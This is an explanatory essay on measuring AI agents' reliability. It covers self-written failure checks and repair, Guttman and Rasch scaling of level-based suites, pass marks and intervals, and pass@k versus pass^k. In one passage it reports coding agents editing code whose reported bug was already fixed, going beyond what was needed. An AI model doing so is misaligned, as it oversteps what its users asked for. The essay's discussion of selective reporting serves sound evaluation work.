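1. The agent writes a program and improves it over several rounds of testing. In some versions of the experiment, it also has to write checks that run at every step and test the assumptions behind the program.
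2. The researchers freeze the program and run it in a changed environment where the task is still possible. Most of the changes come from separate AI sessions that have not seen the programs.
3. If the program keeps less than half of its original score, it has failed. The researchers record whether its checks raised an alarm.
4. They call the agent back after every failure, with or without an alarm, and do not tell it what has changed. They then score the revised program.

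Codex's programs had high scores before the changes, but its checks missed at least half of the failures in four of the five kinds of task.

| Task | Programs with checks | Failures | Missed by the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, an arcade game | 20 | 168 | 52% |
| Kangaroo, an arcade game | 6 | 22 | 55% |
| Adjusting the capacity of a simulated online service | 4 | 25 | 64% |
| AppWorld, compiling daily reports from several apps | 4 | 28 | 89% |
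| Craftax, a survival game | 3 | 8 | 0% |

These percentages are rough, especially in the lower rows, which cover few programs. Five of the changes also caused 187 of the 295 failures that Cao and colleagues recorded in their Seaquest experiments.

A check can miss a complete failure. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and rescues divers, and one program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. When a change to the game made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached another one, so the check had nothing to test and raised no alarm while rescues fell to zero. A simple rule that raises an alarm when successes drop below half their usual number missed only 7 per cent of the Seaquest failures.

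#### Repair once somebody calls

When the researchers called Codex back, it repaired most of the failures that had raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the online service and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs without any checks. A repair counted if it restored at least half of the original score, and the repaired Seaquest programs averaged 81 per cent of it. The results are also evidence that Codex can fix programs it wrote earlier, although these programs had worked until the environment changed.

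In the online service, two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, usually failed to repair their programs even after a call, so better alarms would have helped them much less.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much score is lost when a program fails without calling for repair by replaying ten-day runs in which the environment changed before the fourth day. In Seaquest, programs that failed and got no repair reached 35 per cent of their normal ten-day score. They reached 46 per cent when their own checks triggered the repair calls, and 81 per cent when the calls came from a separate monitor that had learned what normal runs look like. Replacing Codex with a perfect repairer while keeping the programs' own checks would have added only about one point. A test suite that always tells the agent about the bug would not detect this weakness in the programs' checks.

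#### What the agent knows about its checks

Codex wrote much better checks after Cao and colleagues added a paragraph to its instructions saying that only a failed check would call the agent back. In its new programs, the share of failures that the checks missed fell from 69 to 6 per cent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 per cent in AppWorld. All 16 new Seaquest programs now checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit. Three open models given the same paragraph still missed 84 to 100 per cent of AppWorld failures.

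Codex could therefore write useful alarms but did not do so until it knew what they were for. The experiment tests whether an agent thinks to watch for failure only when the paragraph is left out; otherwise it tests whether the agent can do so on request. A developer who wants a reliable product should include the paragraph, but the result is then weaker evidence that the agent would notice problems unprompted.

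#### False alarms

A test of whether an agent notices faults needs cases without a fault as well as cases with one, because an agent that always reports a fault will never miss one. When Cao and colleagues told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, its monitors caught all the failures but also raised an alarm in 99.8 per cent of normal episodes. The perfect result in Craftax needs the same caution, because the checks there raised an alarm in 32 per cent of cases where a changed environment had not made the program fail.

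In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark entirely from such cases. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, installed the official fix for each and gave the agent the old bug report. The right response was to make no changes outside tests and documentation. The five models they tested made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65 per cent of cases.

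When the reported bug had already been fixed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code alone in 65 per cent of cases. An instruction to reproduce the bug before editing made almost no difference, but when the instruction also said to make no changes if the bug was gone, the figure rose to 80.5 per cent. The agent identified the bug as already fixed about equally often under both instructions, but sometimes edited the program anyway, apparently because it treated a bug report as a request for a patch.

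On 150 tasks with a faulty or incomplete fix already in place, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone more often with the better instruction (81.3 per cent of cases) than without it (70.7 per cent). Newer models may be better at judging both when code still needs a change and when it doesn't, but a test with only one kind of case could reward an agent for always editing or for never editing.

### Applying this to the calendar bug

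The calendar tool is part of the office assistant's harness, so fixing it counts as harness repair if the company installs the patch and the restarted assistant books the weekly meeting correctly. The company's developers wrote the tool, so the assistant was not fixing a program it had written. A user noticed the bug, so the result is no evidence that the assistant can notice bugs itself. If the assistant had several tries with test results in between, the company would need to compare its success with that of the same number of fresh attempts before crediting it with learning from its errors.

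Suppose a developer points to the line that adds 168 hours to each meeting's time. The assistant still has to work out why this is wrong in some weeks and change it without breaking anything else, but it no longer has to locate the fault. The company could claim that the assistant repaired part of its harness, but not that the assistant diagnosed the fault from a user's complaint.

Planting a bug is useful for testing whether the assistant notices problems, because the developers know exactly what is wrong and can repeat the test with and without the bug. They could install the faulty calendar tool, leave the original invitation for 10:00 in the inbox, and ask the assistant to list next week's meetings. An alert assistant would point out that the calendar shows the meeting at 11:00. In half of the runs, the tool would work correctly, and any report of a fault would count as a false alarm.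 The test should not reveal to the assistant that it is taking part in a search for bugs.

A planted bug may be easier to detect than an accidental one, because the people who plant it know what the system's checks cover. The Seaquest experiments partly support this. Codex's checks missed 39 per cent of failures caused by changes the researchers had written, but 59 per cent of those caused by changes from the isolated sessions. The company could reduce this risk by asking someone who has not seen the assistant's checks to write the bug, or by restoring a real bug from the tool's history.

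Picking a bug after seeing the assistant fix it weakens the evidence more. Suppose the assistant has a one in ten chance of fixing any given bug. If the developers try it on ten bugs, there is a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that it will fix at least one. If they then include only one that it fixed in their suite, the assistant's score will be one out of one. The patch may be good, and it shows that the assistant fixed that bug at least once. But the score doesn't measure how often the assistant fixes bugs, because the developers would have left out any bug it failed to fix. To avoid this, they could choose the bug before the first run or publish the results for all ten.

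## Does passing a higher level imply passing the lower ones?

The company calls its suite a ladder, which implies that an agent that can fix the real bug can also complete the goal chains and the tool tasks. If so, a reader needs to know only the highest level an agent has passed. Otherwise, an agent might be able to repair software but not arrange a meeting, and reporting only its highest level would hide that weakness.

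An agent that can repair the calendar tool may still fail the level-one test. The repair shows that it can make some tool calls, but those calls read files, edit code and run tests, while the dentist task uses the calendar itself. An agent trained heavily in programming could fix the bug and still get the dates wrong in the dentist task.

### Guttman's cumulative scale

The sociologist Louis Guttman described this kind of order in 1944. On a cumulative scale, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. In arithmetic, for instance, a pupil who can subtract can also add, but may not be able to multiply. You can then tell from a pupil's total which items they passed.

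With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, a three-level suite has eight possible patterns. Four fit the scale (000, 100, 110 and 111) and four break it (010, 001, 011 and 101). The coefficient of reproducibility measures how well a set of results fits:

coefficient of reproducibility = 1 − errors ÷ total responses

An error is a pass or fail that differs from the one the scale predicts. The usual standard is 0.90, which *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) attributes to Guttman's 1950 work. The table applies the formula to four made-up agents.

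| Agent | Result | Levels passed | Prediction from the total | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 111 | 3 | 111 | 0 |
| B | 110 | 2 | 110 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 101 | 2 | 110 | 2 |

There are 2 errors in 12 responses, so the coefficient is 0.83 and the suite misses the standard. It would reach the standard under Guttman's own rule, which compares each result with the closest pattern that fits the scale. The result 101 is one change away from both 100 and 111, which gives 1 error in 12 and a coefficient of 0.92. Linacre (1992), in *Stochastic Guttman Order*, prefers predicting from the total because Guttman's rule can leave two predictions tied, as it does here.

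Neither figure shows that, in this example, an agent's result on level three gives no information about its result on level two. One of the two agents that passed level three also passed level two, as did one of the two that failed level three. Swapping the two levels would leave the coefficient unchanged.

### High agreement by chance

The coefficient can be high even when the levels are unrelated. Suppose that 95 per cent of agents pass level one, 50 per cent pass level two and 5 per cent pass level three, and that passing one level makes no difference to the chance of passing another. The expected coefficient is about 0.97, because about 90 per cent of agents pass level one and fail level three. Their patterns are 100 or 110, both of which fit the scale. If half of the agents passed each level, the expected coefficient would be 0.67.

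Kenny and Rubin (1977), in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*, proposed two ways to calculate what chance alone would produce. The simpler one treats the items as independent, as in the example above. A second coefficient builds this comparison in:

coefficient of scalability = 1 − errors ÷ errors expected by chance

By convention it should be at least 0.60, but for the four agents in the table it is zero. All four passed level one and half passed each of the other levels, so chance alone would produce two errors, which is the number observed.

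The coefficient also depends on which agents are tested. In simulations, Linacre found that it reaches 0.90 only if the people tested differ widely in ability. A developer could therefore raise the coefficient by adding some very weak and very strong agents, whose patterns of 000 and 111 fit any order of the levels. A suite that stops testing an agent after its first failed level would always score a perfect 1, because it could never record a pass above a failed level, such as 101.

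### The Rasch model

Guttman's scale has no room for an agent's luck on a particular run. The Rasch model replaces his fixed predictions with probabilities. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*, both on the same scale:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

An agent whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of success. That chance rises towards 100 per cent as ability increases relative to difficulty, and falls towards zero as it decreases. An agent can therefore be expected to occasionally fail an easier level and pass a harder one. For example, an agent with a 60 per cent chance of passing level two and a 40 per cent chance of passing level three will do this 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4).

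In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to the results of 11 agents on 250 security tasks. In each task, the agent receives a real open-source project into which the researchers have inserted security flaws, and must find and fix them without being told what or where they are. A patch passes if it blocks the researchers' attacks and the project's existing functions still work. Each agent attempted every task four times. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 67.1 per cent of its attempts.

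The agents fell into three tiers. Under the statistical model, the chance of success on a task of median difficulty is 77 per cent for the top tier, 61 per cent for the middle tier and 42 per cent for the lower tier. For 66 of the 250 tasks, the strongest agent's estimated chance of success is below 50 per cent, though this count is considerably uncertain (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). A plain average doesn't show how many tasks are this difficult for the agent.

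#### What the model assumes

The model assumes that agents differ only in a single ability, so an agent that is better than another on one task must be better on every task. On the median task, the top tier's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are about 4.6 times the lower tier's, and the model applies the same ratio to every task. On a harder task where the top tier had a 40 per cent chance of success, the lower tier would have about 13 per cent.

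The results of Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues give some reason to doubt that passing a higher level implies passing the lower ones. Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon solved 198, 197 and 193 tasks at least once in four attempts. On a perfect cumulative scale, the other two agents would have solved all 193 of Gemini's tasks, and the three together would have solved 198. But only 159 tasks were solved by all three, and together they solved 226. Luck explains part of the mismatch, because an agent with a 20 per cent chance of solving a task fails all four attempts 41 per cent of the time. But the leading agent also varied by class of security flaw, and GPT-6 Astra, which came fourth overall, led in three of the ten classes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues do not report a test of whether a single ability could explain the results.

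Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, discuss alternatives from human testing. One lists the separate skills each person has and the skills each question needs. People with all the needed skills usually answer correctly but sometimes slip, and people who lack one can still succeed by guessing or using a shortcut. Another alternative arranges the skills in a network where some are prerequisites for others. The network is closer than a single ability to the view of the ladder's designers, who think that repair depends on planning and planning on tool use. If many agents had the pattern 101, the designers could conclude that repair does not need whatever the goal chains test.

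All these models treat errors as random and independent, which Jo and Wilson consider wrong for AI systems. A change of wording or settings can shift many answers at once. For example, an agent whose harness cannot read its tool calls will fail all three levels for the same reason. Its pattern of 000 would seem to support the ladder but would not be evidence about the order of the skills.

### A hierarchy drawn from failed runs

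Some researchers start from agents' failures and then work out an order of levels. For *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI gave agents 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The best model, GPT-5.2, completed 61 per cent. The researchers then sorted the failures into five levels.

| Level | Example of a failure |
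|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | Asked for gold-tier customers with urgent tickets, Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID |
| 2. Planning | Asked who had ordered a recalled product, two models entered its name as the product ID when they should have looked up the ID first |
| 3. Adaptability | Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", found nothing and reported that the shop did not sell the brand, which the database spelled "VortexLabs" |
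| 4. Groundedness (keeping to the facts at hand) | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024, although its instructions gave the date as September 2025 |
| 5. Common sense | GPT-5 did not classify a refund request as a return, although the customer mentioned that the package had arrived |

Ritchie and colleagues report that weaker models failed mostly at levels one and two, and stronger models at levels four and five. This is useful, but it doesn't test whether the levels form a scale. They did not build separate tasks for each level, so there are no patterns of passes and failures to check. They describe the differences between models in words and leave counting the failures at each level to future work.

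The order may also partly reflect when each skill is needed during a task. If a model cannot retrieve the customer's message, the run can't show whether it would have understood it. Ritchie and colleagues note that weak models rarely got far enough for common sense to be the main obstacle, so their failed runs don't show how much common sense they have. Testers could find out by giving every model the message directly.

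The boundaries between the levels are also loose. The first two examples in the table are nearly the same mistake, a word in a field that needs an ID, but they count as failures at different levels. Ritchie and colleagues caution that the capabilities can "overlap, reinforce each other, and evolve in parallel", and that even the best models sometimes make basic errors with tools. They recommend the hierarchy as a way to diagnose weaknesses, and it can help a developer decide what to fix even if passing a higher level does not imply passing the lower ones.

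### Levels that turn up one variable

Each level of the invented suite and of Surge AI's hierarchy involves a different kind of task. Other designers keep the kind of task the same and increase something they can count. GAIA's three levels come close to this, although they are based on the number of steps and tools in the question writers' solutions rather than an agent's.

#### Breakpoint

Hariharan, Girit and colleagues (2025), in *Breakpoint*, tested models on repairing damaged functions in real programs. They made the tasks harder by choosing longer functions, functions that more of the program depended on (directly or through a short chain of calls), or several related functions at once. The models, which are now old, solved up to 55 per cent of the easiest tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini solved none of the tasks with four damaged functions.

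When the researchers deleted a function and told the agent which one to rewrite, the agent was less likely to succeed if the function was longer or more central. An increase of one standard deviation in length cut the odds of success by about 55 per cent, and the same increase in centrality cut them by about 20 per cent. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success would drop to about 31 per cent in the first case and 44 per cent in the second. Longer and more central functions were harder for every model, which is good evidence of an order of difficulty.

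When the agent had to find the damaged function itself, length and centrality no longer clearly explained which tasks were hard. Success depended largely on whether the agent found the right function, and models that found it repaired it in 59 to 92 per cent of tasks. A variable that ranks one kind of task by difficulty may therefore fail to rank a closely related kind.

#### BuggyMLE

*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of bugs in 22 machine-learning projects, using four versions of each with 1, 5, 10 or roughly 50 bugs. An agent had to find and fix every bug without a description of any of them. A project counted as repaired only if its performance returned to at least 99 per cent of the original, the affected code still ran, and a language model confirmed that each bug was properly fixed.

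The table shows how many of the 22 projects each model repaired. The last two rows show versions of one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, that the researchers trained themselves.

| Model | 1 bug | 5 bugs | 10 bugs | About 50 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen, trained on easy tasks | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
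| Qwen, trained on hard tasks | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

More bugs made the work harder for nearly all of the 14 models tested. Only Sonnet ever did better on a harder level, and by just one project. The levels order tasks by difficulty about as well as could be expected with 22 projects.

The ranking of the agents changed from level to level. Haiku repaired far more single-bug projects than Gemini, but Gemini repaired three ten-bug projects and Haiku repaired none. If the pass marks were 11 projects on the first level and 3 on the third, Gemini would fail the first and pass the third. The difference on ten-bug projects is small, so the change in ranking could be luck.

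The two Qwen models are stronger evidence because they differ only in their training. The one trained on hard tasks did better than the other with five and ten bugs but worse with one. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor result on single bugs to the mismatch between training and test. Since training can improve a model on the higher levels and leave it worse on the lowest, passing a higher level does not guarantee passing the lower ones.

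Increasing one variable, such as the number of bugs, can also require a new skill. Opus repaired 21 of the 22 single-bug projects. If it had fixed each of five bugs independently at that rate, it would have repaired about 17 of the five-bug projects, but it repaired 7, so compounding errors explain only part of the drop. With ten bugs, Opus restored 92 per cent of the original performance on average but often left some bugs in place. An agent with ten bugs to fix has to keep looking after performance recovers, which an agent with one bug doesn't need to do. The top level also openly changes a second variable, project size, which roughly doubles.

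### A separate scale for each demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces a single order of levels with 18 separate scales. Each scale grades how much a question requires one thing, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding what other people believe. Grades run from 0, for not at all, to "5 or above". GPT-4o graded 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its grades agreed well with those of five people on a sample.

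A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 for natural science. Unlike an ability in the Rasch model, this score does not depend on which other models took the test. Each model gets a profile of 18 abilities. In a simplified example from Zhou and colleagues, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 would probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand exceeds its second ability and its strength on the third scale does not make up for that.

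One of the scales, volume, measures how long a task would take a fully competent person. It separates tasks that are hard from tasks that are merely long. Getting ten simple additions all right is harder than getting one right, but it takes no more mathematical skill. Similarly, an agent that fails a long chain of goals may still have every skill that the single tasks test.

The scales were applied to 15 language models answering text questions, so they may not work for agents. However, Zhou and colleagues found that the 18 grades predicted success on unfamiliar benchmarks better than methods that learned directly from the text of the questions. Few suites with levels have undergone such a demanding check.

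Designers who skip such a check usually rely on what people find hard, which can be a poor guide to what models find hard. In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic with human ratings of difficulty, Qwen3-8B-Base answered 73.1 per cent of the hard questions correctly and 50.0 per cent of the medium ones. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) compares how people and language models grade pupils' short answers. The questions that human graders disagreed on were not reliably the ones that the models graded badly.

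### When developers can claim an order

Developers can establish an order of difficulty fairly easily by running a varied group of agents on every level, even after an agent fails one, and checking that success falls from each level to the next. To claim that passing a higher level implies passing a lower one, they also need to show that agents that pass the higher level do better on the lower level than agents that fail the higher one. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (2024) uses a similar measure, the chance that a model solves an easier problem given that it has solved a harder one, and includes cases where GPT-4 solved only the harder problem.

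Suppose 10 of 40 agents pass level three, and 9 of those 10 also pass level two. If only 9 of the other 30 pass level two, the pass rates are 90 per cent and 30 per cent, so passing level three is informative about level two. If 27 of the other 30 pass level two, the rate is 90 per cent in both groups, and level two is just easy. Only one agent passes level three without level two in either case, so counting such exceptions would not distinguish the two cases. The developers should also state the order of the levels before they see the results, and repeat the test with agents they did not use to choose that order.

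The company has tested only one agent, the office assistant, which passed all three levels (pattern 111). That result fits every possible order of the levels, so it isn't evidence for any of them. The company could run a dozen other models in the same harness and add more bugs to the top level, since one bug is too few to estimate a success rate. Until then, it should report the three scores separately. The table adds a second, made-up agent for comparison.

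| Agent | Tool tasks | Goal chains | Real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | 9 of 10 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 1 |
| Second agent | 9 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 1 |

On a ladder, the second agent would be at level one if the company counted consecutive passes from the bottom, and at level three if it counted the highest pass. A customer who wants help arranging meetings would learn more from the middle column than from either level.

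## What does a pass mark mean?

The company's pass marks for the three levels are 8 of 10 tool tasks, 3 of 5 goal chains and 1 of 1 bugs. A pass mark turns a score into a yes or a no. The value of a pass as evidence depends on why the company chose those numbers and how much so few tasks can reveal about the assistant.

### Where pass marks come from

Many pass marks are conventions. An answer in MCP-Atlas passes if it covers 75 per cent of the expected facts, and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* counts a task as passed at 95 per cent of the available score. Such conventions let people compare agents under the same rule, but they don't show that an agent just above the pass mark is good enough for any particular use.

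Designers can also base the pass mark on human performance. People answered 92 per cent of GAIA's questions correctly, so an agent that reaches 92 per cent is as accurate as those people on those questions. Measuring people first can prevent an unfair mark. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so a pass mark of 90 per cent would have failed the human developers too. But matching people may not be enough. If office workers double-book one meeting in ten, an assistant that matches them will double-book just as often.

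A pass mark can instead follow from the reliability that a particular use requires. Suppose it takes a person ten minutes to arrange a meeting. With the assistant, she spends two minutes checking the result, plus 30 minutes putting things right whenever it has failed. The assistant saves her time on average if

2 + 30 × failure rate < 10

so it has to succeed more than 73 per cent of the time. If a wrong booking costs 100 minutes, perhaps because a client has travelled for nothing, it has to succeed more than 92 per cent of the time. The company's mark of three chains in five is too low in both cases. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) proposes a statistical version of this reasoning, which converts the stakeholders' aversion to risk into a confidence level and derives the threshold from that.

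### Asking experts where to draw the line

Educational testers often set a pass mark, or cut score, by expert judgement. In the Angoff method, which the psychometrician William Angoff described in 1971, each expert pictures a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The testers add up each expert's estimates and average the totals to get the cut score.

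For the ten tool tasks, an expert might give a barely acceptable assistant a 90 per cent chance of passing each of seven easy tasks and a 60 per cent chance of passing each of three harder ones. The expected number of passes is then 8.1, which supports the company's mark of 8. If the developers replaced the harder tasks with easy ones, the mark would rise to 9, because the method adjusts the mark to the difficulty of the test.

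Applying this to agents is awkward because few people have a clear picture of a borderline office assistant, whereas experienced teachers have met many borderline pupils. Agent suites do use expert judgement, but usually to decide what counts as good work. FrontierCode's maintainers, for example, chose the blockers but did not estimate what share of the tasks an acceptable agent would complete.

A grader that is too strict or too lenient can effectively shift even a carefully chosen pass mark. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an overly strict language model graded exam essays against a fixed threshold. Even after calibration, 26 per cent of all the essays fell on the wrong side of it.

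### Moving the cut-off

Designers who settle on a conventional mark can at least check how much their results depend on it. *EVERYDAY BENCH* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday jobs, such as planning a trip or comparing products on live websites. At least three people agreed on the criteria for each job. A language model then scored each part of the agent's work from 1 to 5. A job passed if the weighted score was at least 85 per cent and no part scored below 3.

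Huang and colleagues recomputed the results for 19 model-harness combinations at five cut-offs. The table gives the share of jobs passed, overall and for three of the models, each in its developer's own harness.

| Cut-off | All 19 combinations | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53.9% | 85.7% | 74.0% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 44.1% | 75.3% | 67.5% | 50.6% |
| 85% | 31.7% | 54.5% | 49.4% | 42.9% |
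| 90% | 18.4% | 33.8% | 33.8% | 29.9% |
| 95% | 7.4% | 11.7% | 10.4% | 11.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 passes either 86 or 12 per cent of everyday jobs, depending on the cut-off. The order of the agents changed much less. At cut-offs from 75 to 90 per cent, the correlation with the ranking at 85 per cent stayed at 0.94 or higher, where 1 means an identical ranking. It fell to 0.87 at a cut-off of 95 per cent, where so few jobs passed that one or two could change an agent's place. *Claw-Eval* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another agent benchmark, with stable rankings near its chosen threshold of 0.75 and less agreement further away. A conventional pass mark may therefore be enough for comparing agents, but anyone claiming that an agent is good enough needs to justify the mark.

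The standard a pass mark represents can change even if the number stays the same. Huang and colleagues scored one set of finished jobs, then scored the same set again 30 days later. The average score had dropped from 69.0 to 61.4 per cent because prices and other details on the cited web pages had changed.

### What a few tasks can show

A score of 8 out of 10 estimates the agent's underlying success rate. An exact 95 per cent interval gives the range of rates reasonably compatible with that score. An agent whose underlying rate was at the lower end of the interval would score 8 or higher only 2.5 per cent of the time, and one at the upper end would score 8 or lower equally rarely.

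| Level | Score needed to pass | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tool tasks | 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| Goal chains | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Real bug | 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |

The assistant's actual nine tool tasks give an interval of 55 to almost 100 per cent. The result from the single bug rules out very little, since even an agent that fixes one such bug in 40 would sometimes succeed on its only attempt.

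Weak agents can therefore pass the whole suite by luck. Suppose an agent's true success rates are 90 per cent on tool tasks, 50 per cent on goal chains and 30 per cent on bugs. The table shows its chances of passing if it gets one attempt at each level, and if it gets three and the company keeps the best result.

| Level | True rate | One attempt | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool tasks | 90% | 93% | Over 99% |
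| Goal chains | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| Real bug | 30% | 30% | 66% |
| All three levels | | 14% | 57% |

Retries quadruple the company's chance of an announcement without improving the agent. If the company ran the whole suite three times and published the best complete run, the chance would be 36 per cent. The chance is higher when the company picks its best result for each level, because it can then combine the best chains from one run with the bug fix from another. A grader that accepts wrong work would raise all these figures.

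Good agents can also fail through bad luck. An agent with true success rates of 90, 80 and 80 per cent on the three levels would fail at least one of them about 30 per cent of the time if it had a single attempt.

#### More runs or more tasks?

The company could reduce the role of luck by repeating its five chains or by writing new ones. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty. An agent's result on one task varies from run to run, and its success rate varies from task to task. If the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters, then

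variance of the average score = (*B* + *W* ÷ *N*) ÷ *M*

where *M* is the number of tasks and *N* the number of runs of each. *B* is the variance of the success rates between tasks, and *W* is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs shrink only the part that contains *W*, while more tasks shrink both.

Suppose the assistant succeeds 90 per cent of the time on two-fifths of all possible chains, 50 per cent on one-fifth and 10 per cent on the rest. *B* is then 0.128 and *W* is 0.122. The standard deviation of its average score (the square root of the variance) would be as follows:

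| Test | Total runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Five chains, once each | 5 | 22 points |
| Five chains, four times each | 20 | 18 points |
| Twenty different chains, once each | 20 | 11 points |

For the same number of runs, the company learns much more about how the assistant handles requests in general by testing new chains than by repeating the old five. Repeating them is better only if the company wants to know how reliably the assistant completes those five. Neither helps if the chains are unlike what users ask for.

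### A verdict that stayed undecided

A test can account for uncertainty by comparing the whole confidence interval with the pass mark. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) does this with 142 questions about Australian medical policy, such as which vaccines the government funds and at what age. Models pass if the leading model's whole 95 per cent interval lies above the pass mark, and fail if it lies below. If the interval crosses the pass mark, the verdict is that the test needs more questions. *AusClinBench* tests language models on answering questions and doesn't test agents, but the same rule works for any pass rate.

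GPT-6 Astra Pro led the 28 models, correctly answering 127 of the 137 questions that counted, or 92.7 per cent. Its interval, from 87.1 to 96.0 per cent, included the 95 per cent threshold, so the verdict was undecided. Epstein calculates that if the model kept scoring 92.7 per cent, the whole interval would fall below the threshold after about 350 questions. To pass with only 137 questions, a model would have to answer at least 136 correctly.

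Epstein, a general practitioner, set the threshold at 90 per cent in July, before testing any model, and raised it to 95 per cent in September after seeing results. The stated reason was that an error rate of one in ten is too high for rules that decide a bill or a vaccination. That reason is based on how reliable the models need to be, but 95 per cent is one doctor's judgement, not an official standard. The interval also includes 90 per cent, so the change did not alter the verdict. But it did make "models fail" easier to reach, and Epstein discloses that this verdict would have meant continuing the project. A company that adjusts its pass mark after seeing its own agent's scores would be tempted to lower it.

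One or two mistakes in the answer key can also matter when a score is near the threshold. If two of the leader's answers that were marked correct turned out to be wrong, its whole interval would drop below 95 per cent. One answer in an earlier release had been out of date for years. No clinicians have taken the test, so nobody knows whether doctors working from memory would score above or below 95 per cent.

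### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When an agent attempts the same task several times, testers can report how often at least one attempt succeeds or how often they all do. For a task with success rate *p* and *k* independent attempts:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

If an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of independent attempts, it has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and a 51 per cent chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). A high pass@3 supports the claim that the agent can do the task if something reliable picks out a successful attempt. It suits programming, where tests can reject bad attempts before anyone uses them, and tests of dangerous abilities, where one success may be enough to do harm. A high pass^3 supports the claim that a user can depend on the agent every time. This matters more for an assistant that sends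 emails, which cannot be recalled after a failed attempt.

An average success rate over different tasks doesn't determine pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts at a task succeeds, or pass^3, the chance that all three do. Suppose two assistants each succeed in half of all attempts. One has a 50 per cent chance on every task, so its pass@3 is 88 per cent and its pass^3 is 13 per cent. The other always succeeds on half of the tasks and never on the rest, so both figures are 50 per cent. Users can learn which tasks to give the second assistant, but the first might fail at any task.

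Real agents fall somewhere in between. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), agents attempted 507 tasks in simulated business software 20 times each.

| Model | At least one success in 20 (pass@20) | Success every time (pass^20, estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

A developer who kept the best of 20 attempts could report that Kimi K3 solves nearly everything. Claude Opus 5 was the most dependable model, with a pass^20 (the chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts) of 47.5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single attempts, with 58.3 per cent, but second on pass^20, with 46.9 per cent. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^20 would have been practically zero (0.583²⁰), so its successes must be concentrated in tasks that it almost always completes.

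The pass^20 figures are somewhat inflated because they are calculated by raising each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs still counts as 36 per cent of a pass (0.95²⁰). GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7 per cent.

Retries do not help with every kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave GLM-5.3-Flash three attempts at each of its analytical tasks. In one category of 48 tasks, the model got 26 right at least once and 15 right on all three attempts. In another category of 18 tasks, it never got any right.

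### Reliability as more than repeated success

A high pass^k does not measure what happens when conditions change or when the agent fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its standards from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides reliability into four parts with twelve measures in total.

| Part | What testers ask | Example with the office assistant |
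|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does it do the same thing on each run? | It books the dentist on Monday's run but not on Tuesday's |
| Robustness | Does it cope with faults and small changes? | The calendar tool times out, or a field has a new name |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its success? | It reports 90 per cent confidence but is right half the time |
| Safety | How bad are its failures? | It forgets an agenda, or deletes the whole calendar |

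One measure of consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always fails every task would also score 1, so the measure makes sense only alongside a success rate.

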